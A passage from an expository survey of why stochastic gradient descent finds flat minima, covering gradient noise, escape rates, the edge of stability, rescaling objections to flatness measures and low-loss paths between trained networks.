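because averaging over b examples divides the variance of the gradient by b, and the step multiplies the gradient by η. The square-root rule keeps this quantity fixed. If the number of updates is also the same, the large-batch run takes as many steps as the small-batch run, each with about the same noise.

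The linear rule instead keeps η/b fixed, which is the natural measure of noise over a stretch of training rather than a single step. Moving a given distance downhill takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and the variances of the steps add, so the total noise variance is proportional to η/b.

Hoffer and colleagues also tested noise separately from step size. They kept the learning rate fixed and multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1, which makes the steps noisier without making them longer on average. This worked about as well as raising the learning rate. Other kinds of noise, such as randomly switching off units or changing labels, did not help close the gap. If noise is what matters, it apparently needs the structure that comes from sampling examples.

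### Why the noise is strongest in steep directions

That structure has a simple source. Take a network with a single output and half the squared error as its loss, and let $r_i$ be its error on example i. The gradient for that example is $r_i\nabla f_\theta(x_i)$. Near a good fit, the Hessian and the covariance C of the gradients across examples are approximately

$$H\approx\frac1N\sum_i\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)^{\top},\qquad C\approx\frac1N\sum_i r_i^2\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)^{\top}$$

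The two sums differ only in the weights $r_i^2$. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the gradients of the output, C is roughly the average squared error times H. A direction with ten times the curvature then has ten times the noise variance.

The noise in SGD also shrinks as the errors do, and an interpolating network with exactly zero errors has no sampling noise. A warm fluid, by contrast, jostles a particle equally in all directions and at all times. Huang and Deng warn that the widely used assumption that noise aligns with curvature can be a poor approximation in practice.

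### Escape from a sharp valley

Physicists have a standard way of calculating how long a jostled particle takes to leave a valley, known as Kramers' theory. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, apply it to a valley of curvature λ whose edge is a ridge of height ΔL above the floor. In the notation used here, their escape rate is

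$$k\approx\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\,\Delta L}{\pi T}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta L}{\lambda T}\right)$$

T is the noise level, which is proportional to η/b. The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The steps are small enough to treat training as continuous motion.
- The noise variance is proportional to the curvature, with the same constant throughout the landscape.
- The ridge is high compared with the noise, so escapes are rare.
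- The network leaves along one direction, and the valley keeps its shape while it does so.

The curvature appears inside the exponential, so modest differences in sharpness have large effects. With a ridge of height 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the average number of steps before escape is about:

| Noise level T | Curvature 20 | Curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 62,000 | 1.9 billion |
| 0.002 | 590 | 123,000 |

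At the lower noise level, a network leaves the sharper valley about 31,000 times as fast as the flatter one. If the noise were equally strong in both valleys, the exponential factor would be the same, and the escape rates would differ only in the factor multiplying it, which has a much weaker effect.

*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) tested relationships of this form by simulating each escape 100 times, on test functions and on real training problems. The logarithm of the escape rate varied with sharpness, batch size and learning rate as the formula predicts. When the noise was the same in all directions, the preference for flat minima was polynomial rather than exponential.

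Evidence from ordinary training is less consistent. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, found that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size led to wider minima and "often better generalization". Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, confirmed a more general relationship numerically, but concluded that the 2017 result may not hold beyond the special case it considered. In the experiment reported in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), a higher ratio increased the generalisation error.

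The exponential is also in doubt because it assumes that the noise constant is fixed. With squared error, the noise grows with the loss, so it gets stronger as a network climbs out of a valley. Huang and Deng describe a calculation by Mori and colleagues that accounts for this. In it, the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the loss at the ridge and the loss at the floor, and it follows a power law in the learning rate instead of an exponential. Networks still escape sharp valleys faster than flat ones, so the preference for flat valleys seems better supported than any estimate of its strength.

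### Hopping that freezes

Experiments tend to find that stronger noise gives flatter solutions, but the escape formula implies the opposite for a network that trained forever on a fixed landscape. Doubling the noise in the table shrinks the flatter valley's advantage from 31,000 to 210, so the network would spend a smaller share of its time in that valley.

In a run of 10,000 steps at the lower noise level, a network would usually stay in whichever valley it entered first. At the higher level, it would leave the sharp valley after several hundred steps and probably remain in the flat one to the end. More noise weakens the eventual tendency to settle in the flat valley, but makes the network more likely to reach it before training ends.

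Yang and colleagues develop a fuller version of this argument, in which the landscape changes during training. Early on, the ridges between valleys are low and the network hops across them. Later the ridges rise and the valleys flatten. Flatter valleys also produce less noise, so hopping becomes rarer and eventually stops, which they call freezing. Stronger noise delays freezing until the available valleys are flatter.

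Yang and colleagues' main experiment resembles the one in which Keskar and colleagues switched from small to large batches. They trained a small network on MNIST with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. From many points along the way, they continued with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise and descends into whatever valley the network is already in. Later switches led to flatter solutions with lower test loss, up to a point after which all continuations ended at similar networks. Because the earlier continuations ended in different places, the noise must have done more than move the network around within one valley. Yang and colleagues judged similarity by which test images the networks got wrong, and dated the freezing from the point where the final networks became similar. This usually came no later than when the network first classified every training image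 correctly.

They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size meant later freezing (measured by steps multiplied by learning rate), a wider spread of final weights, and flatter solutions on average. They defined flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

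This is good evidence that SGD moves between valleys early in training and that these moves favour flat ones, at least in a small network. The evidence about generalisation is much weaker, because test accuracy varied only slightly across the settings. Yang and colleagues note that the best of the 20 runs was more accurate under stronger noise, but a wider spread of outcomes would improve the best of 20 even if the average stayed the same. They also report a supplementary experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

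### A limit set by the step size

The learning rate can also keep a network out of a sharp valley, even without noise. As explained earlier, gradient descent with learning rate η can settle in a one-dimensional valley only if the curvature is below 2/η. In many dimensions, the same limit applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and a single unstable direction is enough to stop the network from settling. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out any minimum whose largest eigenvalue exceeds 20, however flat it is in the other directions, while a learning rate of 0.01 raises that limit to 200.

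Small batches tighten the limit. Suppose that every training example has its minimum at θ = 0 but its own curvature, so that the curvature varies from batch to batch around a mean of λ. If its standard deviation is q times the mean, one step multiplies the average of θ² by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2\lambda^2q^2$$

This is below 1 only if

$$\lambda<\frac{2}{\eta\,(1+q^2)}$$

Averaging over b examples makes q² proportional to 1/b. If q = 4 for single examples, then q² = 16/b. With η = 0.1, the limit is 18.8 for batches of 256 and 10 for batches of 16. The network leaves a valley sharper than the limit because the occasional batch with very high curvature throws it further out than the other batches bring it back. This doesn't require a rare escape over a ridge. It suggests another explanation for the large-batch experiments, which is that small batches may find flatter minima because fewer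 minima are stable for them.

It also blurs the line between explanations based on noise and those based on step size. Escape theory assumes that steps are small, and it becomes unreliable near the stability limit. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) makes this objection to the continuous approximation and derives exact results for large learning rates. A simple case shows how much the approximation can miss. If each step in a valley of curvature λ adds gradient noise of variance cλ, the position settles to a variance of

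$$\frac{\eta c}{2-\eta\lambda}$$

whereas the continuous approximation gives ηc/2 at every curvature. With η = 0.1, the true variance is twice the approximation at λ = 10 and 20 times at λ = 19.

Well below the limit, finite steps have a milder effect. Huang and Deng give the standard result that full-batch gradient descent behaves approximately like continuous descent on a slightly different loss:

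$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$$

The extra term penalises steep slopes. In a valley $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, adding it multiplies the curvature by 1 + ηλ/2, which raises the walls of a sharp valley by a greater proportion than those of a flat one. The term is zero at the bottom of both valleys, where the gradient vanishes, so any preference for flat minima from this source must come from the path training takes.

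### The edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary training often comes close to the stability limit. According to *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026), their results show that full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η goes through two phases. In the first, the loss falls smoothly while the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises, a rise known as progressive sharpening. The second phase, called the edge of stability, begins when the eigenvalue reaches about 2/η. The eigenvalue then hovers there, and the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods.

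Hochreiter and Schmidhuber believed that gradient descent moves away from flat regions, and these experiments make that belief much more plausible. Gradient descent moved towards sharper regions until the learning rate prevented it from going further. A low final sharpness then reflects a large learning rate, which the experimenter chose.

On a fixed quadratic, crossing the limit would make training diverge. In a network the curvature changes from place to place, and Damian and colleagues (2022) used this to explain why training survives. According to Huang and Deng, the effect comes from the cubic terms in the expansion of the loss. A toy loss with two variables has the essential part. Let θ be the position across a valley, and let the valley's curvature λ itself be the other variable:

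$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2-a\lambda$$

The product λθ² is the cubic term. The term −aλ, with a positive, makes the loss fall as the valley gets sharper, and it stands in for progressive sharpening. One step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda_t)\,\theta_t,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\left(a-\tfrac12\theta_t^2\right)$$

With η = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the limit is λ = 20. While θ is close to zero, the curvature rises by 0.05 per step. At λ = 19, θ changes sign and shrinks by 10% at each step, but at λ = 21 it changes sign and grows by 10%, so the network begins to bounce between the valley's walls. Once θ reaches 2, the curvature falls by 0.15 per step, because a network high on the walls can reduce its loss by moving to where the valley is wider. When the curvature drops below 20, the bounces shrink and sharpening resumes. The two effects balance at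 λ = 20, with θ alternating between 1 and −1.

This mechanism, self-stabilisation, needs no randomness. It also predicts that the sharpness will end at about 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and about 200 for 0.01, if training lasts long enough. Cohen and colleagues could not tell in advance whether training at a given learning rate would reach the edge of stability, or how early. Among learning rates at which training did not diverge, those that reached the edge soonest had the wildest oscillations and the fastest progress.

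Huang and Deng note that sampling noise usually keeps the sharpness below 2/η. SGD therefore tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch gradient descent with the same learning rate, as expected from the tighter limit for small batches.

Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts (2026) consider an effect that the toy model leaves out, the rotation of the direction of greatest curvature as a real network's weights change. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, this rotation during unstable periods steers gradient descent towards flatter regions. Wang and Roberts call the mechanism the rotational polarity of eigenvectors and see it as part of the reason networks generalise well.

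### How much depends on noise

Large steps and noise can each lead training to flat regions without the other. Full-batch gradient descent can reach them with large steps and no noise. In the two-valley model of Yang and colleagues, both valleys are stable at the chosen step size, and the noise still favours the flatter one. Both mechanisms may be present in an ordinary run of SGD.

Gradient noise and flatness probably account for only a small part of generalisation. In Keskar and colleagues' deep CIFAR-10 network, raising the batch size from 256 to 5,000 examples cut the variance of the gradient about 20-fold and lowered test accuracy from 89.24% to 87.26%. By their measure, the large-batch minimum was also about 100 times as sharp. Noise and flatness might explain the two-point drop, but the network still scored 77 points above the 10% expected from guessing, with much less noise and at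 a much sharper minimum.

One could reply that a 5,000-image batch still leaves some noise, or that even the sharp solutions were flat compared with the worst available. The second reply is hard to dismiss, since interpolating networks that generalise far worse do exist. But the theory would then have to contrast the minima that training finds with the bad ones it almost never finds, instead of contrasting small batches with large ones. An account of how SGD escapes from sharp valleys does not show why even large-batch training avoids those bad minima.

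### Too flat too early

If large steps lead to flat regions, one might try to make the steps as large as possible. Galli and colleagues did this with an algorithm that adjusts the learning rate at every step. It doubles a trial step size until the loss after the step is no longer acceptable, or halves it until the loss is acceptable. The highest acceptable loss may be above the current loss, so the loss can rise for a while. They ran full-batch gradient descent on 5,000-image samples from four datasets, with six kinds of network, and used squared error for the main experiments. The product of learning rate and sharpness was very often above 2 from the beginning of training. With a fixed learning rate, the product may take a long time to reach 2.

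In many runs the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and then stayed there. This turns out to be the lowest value possible. The loss for one image is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(o_k-y_k)^2$$

where $o_k$ is the network's k-th output and $y_k$ its target. The last layer adds a constant, or bias, to each output, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to each bias is 2/K wherever the network is. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can't be smaller than any entry on its diagonal, so with ten classes the sharpness can never fall below 0.2.

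Some runs hit this floor within about 100 steps and learned almost nothing afterwards, with training accuracy no better than random guessing. With ten classes, their loss stuck at 0.09, which is what a network gets if it outputs 0.1 for every class regardless of the image. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the units had outputs close to zero. The gradients for the hidden layers had almost vanished, and only the biases of the last layer still received a useful signal. These points were saddle points rather than minima, because the Hessian had both negative and positive eigenvalues. The loss could still decrease from there, but training reduced it very slowly.

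Other runs came close to the floor later, after about 1,200 steps in one case, and stayed slightly above it. These runs often reached low training loss and high test accuracy.

Galli and colleagues drew a remedy from the theory of self-stabilisation. If the sharpness settles near 2/η, a learning rate of K brings it down to the floor of 2/K, so they kept the learning rate below K, which is 10 for ten classes. The network could then enter slightly sharper valleys, and runs that had failed now succeeded. On photographs of house numbers, capping the learning rate improved training and raised test accuracy, though they say larger experiments are needed to confirm the gains in accuracy. The early trap also appeared with SGD, with vision transformers (a newer type of image network), and with another common loss function.

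The flat minima hypothesis compares networks that fit the training data, so the failed runs don't contradict it. Galli and colleagues warn against comparing the flatness of points with different training losses. A network that ignores its input is extremely flat because most of its weights feed silent units, so changing those weights has no effect. But the experiments do count against treating flatness as a goal in itself. Galli and colleagues' algorithm reached lower sharpness than sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat solutions, and in the runs that reached the floor early, the flattest networks had learned the least.

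## 2017: the rescaling objection to flatness

Two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function even though one is at a flat minimum and the other at a sharp one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this fact to argue that the usual measures of flatness cannot explain generalisation. Their main argument concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input z into max(0, z). Multiplying the input of such a unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing all those in the next layer by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

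The smallest example has one unit, with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. Suppose that the only training example is the input 1 with the target 1. As long as a is positive, the squared error is

$$L(a,b)=(ab-1)^2$$

Every point on the curve ab = 1 with a > 0 fits the example perfectly and computes the same function, max(0, x). The Hessian on this curve is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2b^2&2\\2&2a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

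and its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The zero belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss doesn't change. The other eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), but the two networks agree on every possible input.

In a network with two layers of weights, rescaling changes the Hessian in the same way:

$$\begin{pmatrix}H_{11}&H_{12}\\H_{21}&H_{22}\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-2}H_{11}&H_{12}\\H_{21}&\alpha^{2}H_{22}\end{pmatrix}$$

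The loss becomes flatter in the layer whose weights grew and sharper in the layer whose weights shrank, because a change of 0.1 is 1% of a weight of 10 but 100% of a weight of 0.1.

### The effect on each measure

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 4 | 200 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| Area of the connected region with loss below 0.01 | infinite | infinite |

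Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has rescaled copies whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. The trace at a minimum is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, so it can be made arbitrarily large too. But after rescaling, the trace is $\alpha^{-2}\operatorname{tr}H_{11}+\alpha^2\operatorname{tr}H_{22}$, which cannot fall below $2\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}H_{11}\operatorname{tr}H_{22}}$. In the example this lower bound is 4, reached at (1, 1). So although rescaling can make any flat minimum look sharp, some sharp minima still look sharp however they are rescaled.

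Ignoring a few steep directions does little to avoid the objection. In a deeper network, one can enlarge the layer with the fewest weights and shrink all the others. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, this rescaling can make at least r − m eigenvalues arbitrarily large. With r = 10,000 and m = 1,000, at least 9,000 directions become steep.

When sharpness is measured as the highest loss within a given radius of a minimum, rescaling can shrink the first layer until its norm equals that radius. The search region then includes a point where all the first-layer weights are zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The highest loss in the region is therefore at least that of the best constant output. The sharpness measure of Keskar and colleagues has the same problem because its search box lets even the smallest weights move by 0.001.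 Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches only a random subspace, and Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar flaw in it using ReLU rescaling.

Volume fails differently, because it is infinite for every minimum and so cannot distinguish between them. In the example, the loss is below 0.01 when b lies between 0.9/a and 1.1/a. This strip narrows as a grows, but its area is about 0.46 between a = 1 and a = 10, another 0.46 between 10 and 100, and the same for every further tenfold increase in a, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided that neither layer of weights is all zeros.

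A volume that counts only points reachable along straight lines from the minimum can be finite. Fan and colleagues show that it is the same before and after rescaling in a two-dimensional example, and suggest that it may be more robust than other measures. But this depends on the layers being the same size. Rescaling carries straight lines to straight lines and multiplies volumes by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling its weights multiplies the volume by $2^{1000}$. (Weighting volume by the probability of the random starting weights also makes it finite.)

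Dinh and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't need ReLUs. The choice of coordinates for the weights is arbitrary, and a different choice changes the curvature. Weight normalisation, for example, is a common technique that writes a list of weights w as

$$w=s\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

and trains s and v instead. Making v ten times longer leaves w alone but divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. In these coordinates one can make even the random-subspace measure as low as one likes.

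### What the objection refutes

The argument refutes the claim that a low value on one of these measures is by itself what makes a network generalise, and the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly. The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same predictions, so they have the same test error despite a fifty-fold difference in curvature.

The rescaling argument doesn't show that the minima reached in practice generalise equally well, or that the differences between them are unrelated to geometry. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. They conclude that flatness needs a more careful definition, tied to a stated choice of parameters.

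It also does little to weaken the claim that training favours flat regions, since the scale of the weights affects training even when it doesn't affect the function. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where the curvature is above the stability limit of 20. With very small steps, training in this example keeps a² − b² constant. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.4) ends near (1.02, 0.98), where the curvature is 4.004, close to the lowest possible. To end at (10, 0.1), it would have to start with a² − b² close to 100. Ordinary training may rarely reach such badly unbalanced minima.

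The objection doesn't refute PAC-Bayes bounds either, because they never implied that sharp minima generalise badly. For example, if the prior gives each weight mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior is centred on (1, 1) with standard deviation 0.1 for each weight, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 moves the posterior's centre to (10, 0.1) and changes its standard deviations to 1 and 0.01. The rescaled posterior gives the same functions the same probabilities, so the true error is unchanged, but the divergence rises to 54.1 nats and the bound becomes looser. Since the bound holds for every posterior, one can use whichever equivalent setting gives the lowest value.

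Counterexamples also arise without rescaling. Fan and colleagues trained on more data and found sharp minima that generalise better than flat ones. These would remain counterexamples even under a measure that rescaling doesn't affect.

### Measuring changes relative to the weights

An obvious repair is to measure each change as a fraction of the weight it changes. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Kwon and colleagues with a 2021 training method based on this idea, adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation. The corresponding measure, adaptive sharpness, is

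$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\theta_i}\Big)^2\le\rho^2$$

In the example, changing a by a fraction u and b by a fraction v from any point on the curve gives a loss of $((1+u)(1+v)-1)^2$. With ρ = 0.1, the measure is 0.021 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Keskar and colleagues had come close to this. Their box would have had the same property if it had not also allowed every weight a fixed change of 0.001.

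Adaptive sharpness removes two kinds of rescaling. One applies to whole layers. The other applies to single units, where the weights into one unit grow by a factor of α and the weights out of it shrink by the same factor. Many simpler repairs handle only whole layers. For instance, one can multiply the largest eigenvalue of a layer's part of the Hessian by the squared size of the layer's weights:

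$$\|\theta_l\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H_{l})$$

Doubling a layer quadruples the first factor and divides the second by four, so the measure stays the same. Rescaling a single unit can still change it. For example, suppose a layer has two weights of size 1 that feed separate units, each with curvature 2 and no interaction between them. The measure is (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. If one weight grows to 10 and its unit's outgoing weight shrinks to a tenth of its size, the network computes the same function. The curvature for the larger weight falls to 0.02, but the largest curvature in the layer is still 2, so the measure rises to (100 + 1) × 2 = 202.

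In 2021, Zhang and colleagues raised this problem against several "scale invariant" measures from 2019 and called the general problem unsolved. Two papers from 2019 had already offered ways to deal with unit rescaling, though. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* also defines a measure for each unit separately and takes the sum or maximum. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* measures flatness using products of weights along paths through the network. In the example the only such product is p = ab, and the loss (p − 1)² has curvature 2 everywhere on the curve.

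Filter normalisation applies the same idea to random perturbations. A filter is the set of weights feeding one unit, or one feature detector in a convolutional network. If $\theta_j$ is a filter and $d_j$ is the matching part of a random direction, the method replaces $d_j$ by

$$\frac{\|\theta_j\|}{\|d_j\|}\,d_j$$

Fan and colleagues scale their perturbations by filter norms. This corrects for the rescaling of whole layers but not of single units. Each of a unit's outgoing weights is only one entry in a filter of the next layer, so when those weights shrink, the filters' norms don't shrink in proportion.

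Symmetries other than rescaling can still change adaptive sharpness without changing the network's predictions. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output doesn't change when the same number is added to every score. Adding the same large vector to the final-layer weights of every class therefore changes no prediction. But it makes those weights larger, so adaptive sharpness allows larger changes to them and its value can rise.

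Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow even more changes to the weights that don't affect the output. Their attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the scores the same. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an argument that a meaningful measure of flatness for transformers must treat all equivalent weight settings as one point (in mathematical terms, take a quotient).

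### Relative flatness

Invariance alone doesn't explain why a measure should predict generalisation. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived a measure from an argument about generalisation and obtained most of the invariance along the way. They choose one layer with weight matrix w and call its inputs the features φ(x). For any matrix A,

$$w\,(\varphi(x)+A\varphi(x))=(w+wA)\,\varphi(x)$$

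so disturbing the features has the same effect as disturbing the weights in proportion to their size. A network that tolerates such weight changes also gives stable outputs for inputs whose features resemble those of a training example. Their measure is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

where $w_s$ is the s-th row of w, and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights in rows s and s′. In the one-unit example, it is b² × 2a² = 2 for the outgoing weight at every point on the curve.

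Rescaling a whole layer does not change relative flatness. Neither does rescaling a single unit, unless that unit produces one of the features. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training examples. But the measure describes only the chosen layer, and a non-linear change of coordinates can still change it.

The link to generalisation requires the training examples to represent the data well, and the correct label to stay the same when the features change slightly. The second condition is plausible for photographs, since a slightly different picture of a cat still shows a cat, but less plausible for a task such as deciding whether a number is even.

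A counter-reply from September 2026 concerns how researchers compute relative flatness in practice. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a convenient upper bound for the final layer. For features h, a weight matrix W with one row per class, and predicted probabilities p,

$$\|h\|^2\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W\big)\ \le\ \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2)$$

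Adding the same vector to every row of W changes the bound on the right side but not the exact measure on the left. With two classes, one feature equal to 1, and weights of 1 and −1, both sides are 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the predictions and the exact measure unchanged but raises the bound to 42.4.

Large shifts of this kind may be rare, but Opazo shows that the usual convention of fixing one class's weights at zero doubles the bound on average, compared with weights centred on zero. Researchers have also used the bound as a training penalty, which can push equivalent networks towards different functions. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound solves the problem for this symmetry.

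### Curvature relative to a metric

Changes of coordinates call for a different repair. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, point out that curvature depends on what counts as a step of length 1. A metric is a matrix G that specifies this, by giving a small change δ the squared length $\delta^\top G\delta$. Ordinary distance corresponds to the identity matrix, which is why people usually leave it out. They replace the Hessian by

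$$E=G^{-1}H$$

If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, then at a minimum

$$H\to J^{-\top}HJ^{-1},\qquad G\to J^{-\top}GJ^{-1},\qquad E\to JEJ^{-1}$$

The last change does not affect the trace, determinant or eigenvalues. If a single weight is measured in units ten times smaller, H and G both fall by a factor of 100, so their ratio stays the same.

This answers the argument from changing coordinates but not the one from rescaling, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries within one parameter space to future work. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinates. With the ordinary metric at both, the largest eigenvalue of E is still 4 at the first and 200 at the second. Removing the difference requires a metric that varies from point to point. Choosing G with 1/a² and 1/b² on its diagonal gives 4 at both, which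 amounts to measuring changes relative to the weights again.

The Fisher information matrix is a more principled candidate because it measures how much a change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, take G to be this matrix and define sharpness as the trace of $G^{-1}H$. They prove that this measure is invariant under smooth changes that preserve the function, assuming that G has an inverse. G generally has no inverse in a network with more parameters than it needs. For example, moving along ab = 1 changes no output, so that movement has zero length under the Fisher matrix. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate is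 not exactly invariant.

The Fisher metric can also remove differences that matter for generalisation. With squared error, the Hessian of an interpolating network is proportional to the Fisher matrix computed on the training inputs. Excluding the directions in which both are zero, every eigenvalue of $G^{-1}H$ is the same, so the trace depends only on the number of remaining directions. Two interpolating networks with the same number have the same trace, even if one generalises well and the other badly. Ahmed and colleagues use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, for which the two matrices don't cancel exactly.

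Researchers still disagree about how much invariance a measure needs. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on how evenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread, and treats invariance to rescaling as necessary but not sufficient. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) calls it desirable but not necessary, since rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function. The stricter view is right for a measure meant to explain generalisation by itself. A measure meant only to rank networks trained in similar ways does not need invariance if training leaves their weights on similar scales.

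That condition is less safe to assume when the networks come from different training algorithms. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* discusses whether Muon, a newer alternative to SGD, might favour weight changes other than rescaling that lower the measured sharpness without altering the function the network computes.

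## 2018 to 2026: whether separate runs end in the same basin

The flatness measures discussed so far describe the landscape around a single trained network, but whether two runs end in the same basin depends on the landscape between them. The simplest test is to average their weights. When the runs started from different random weights, the averaged network is usually useless. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two VGG-16 image networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the test error along the straight line between their weights. The error reached 90% in the middle, no better than guessing. For two residual architectures, in which some connections skip layers, the worst errors were 80% and 66%.

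The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between their weights exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. If two networks have training losses of 0.01 and 0.03, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 2.30, that loss exceeds the interpolated value of 0.02 by 2.28, so the barrier is at least 2.28. A high barrier means that the two networks don't share a convex basin, but a curved path between them may still have lower loss.

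### Curved paths

In 2018, two groups independently reported finding low-loss paths between separately trained networks. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) adapted a method that chemists use to find the lowest-energy path for a reaction. The method places a chain of points on the straight line between two trained networks and uses gradient descent to lower the loss at each point. If the points followed the full gradient, they would gather near the two networks and leave the high-loss region between them unsampled. The method therefore discards the part of the gradient that points along the chain, so each point moves only at right angles to it. It adds another point wherever the loss between neighbouring points is still high.

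A single search can get stuck on a poor route. Draxler and colleagues dealt with this by joining paths end to end. If a path from network A to network B has a highest loss of $L_{AB}$, and one from B to C has a highest loss of $L_{BC}$, then the best path from A to C satisfies

$$L_{AC}\le\max(L_{AB},\,L_{BC})$$

For ten networks, nine good paths are therefore enough to connect all 45 pairs, and the search can replace a bad path with a detour. They trained ten networks of each type from different random weights. These are some of their averages:

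| Network and data | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

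The rises were tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, and they generally shrank as the networks became wider and deeper. But the loss of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 still rose sevenfold along the path, so whether there are "essentially no barriers" depends partly on the scale used.

Garipov and colleagues used a simpler path, made of two straight segments that meet at a bend. The two trained networks stay fixed and only the bend moves. At each step, their method picks a random point on the path and adjusts the bend to lower the loss at that point, which minimises the average

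$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\phi_\theta(t))\big]$$

where θ is the bend and $\phi_\theta(t)$ is the point a fraction t of the way along. For a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, the training loss and the test error were nearly constant along the path. The path wasn't unique, either. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart, produced bends 29.6 apart.

### Why width makes paths possible

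A very small example shows both why straight lines fail and why curved paths can succeed. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

The two units have incoming weights of 1 and −1, and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. The first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the output is x in both cases. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes x. Researchers call this freedom to reorder units permutation symmetry.

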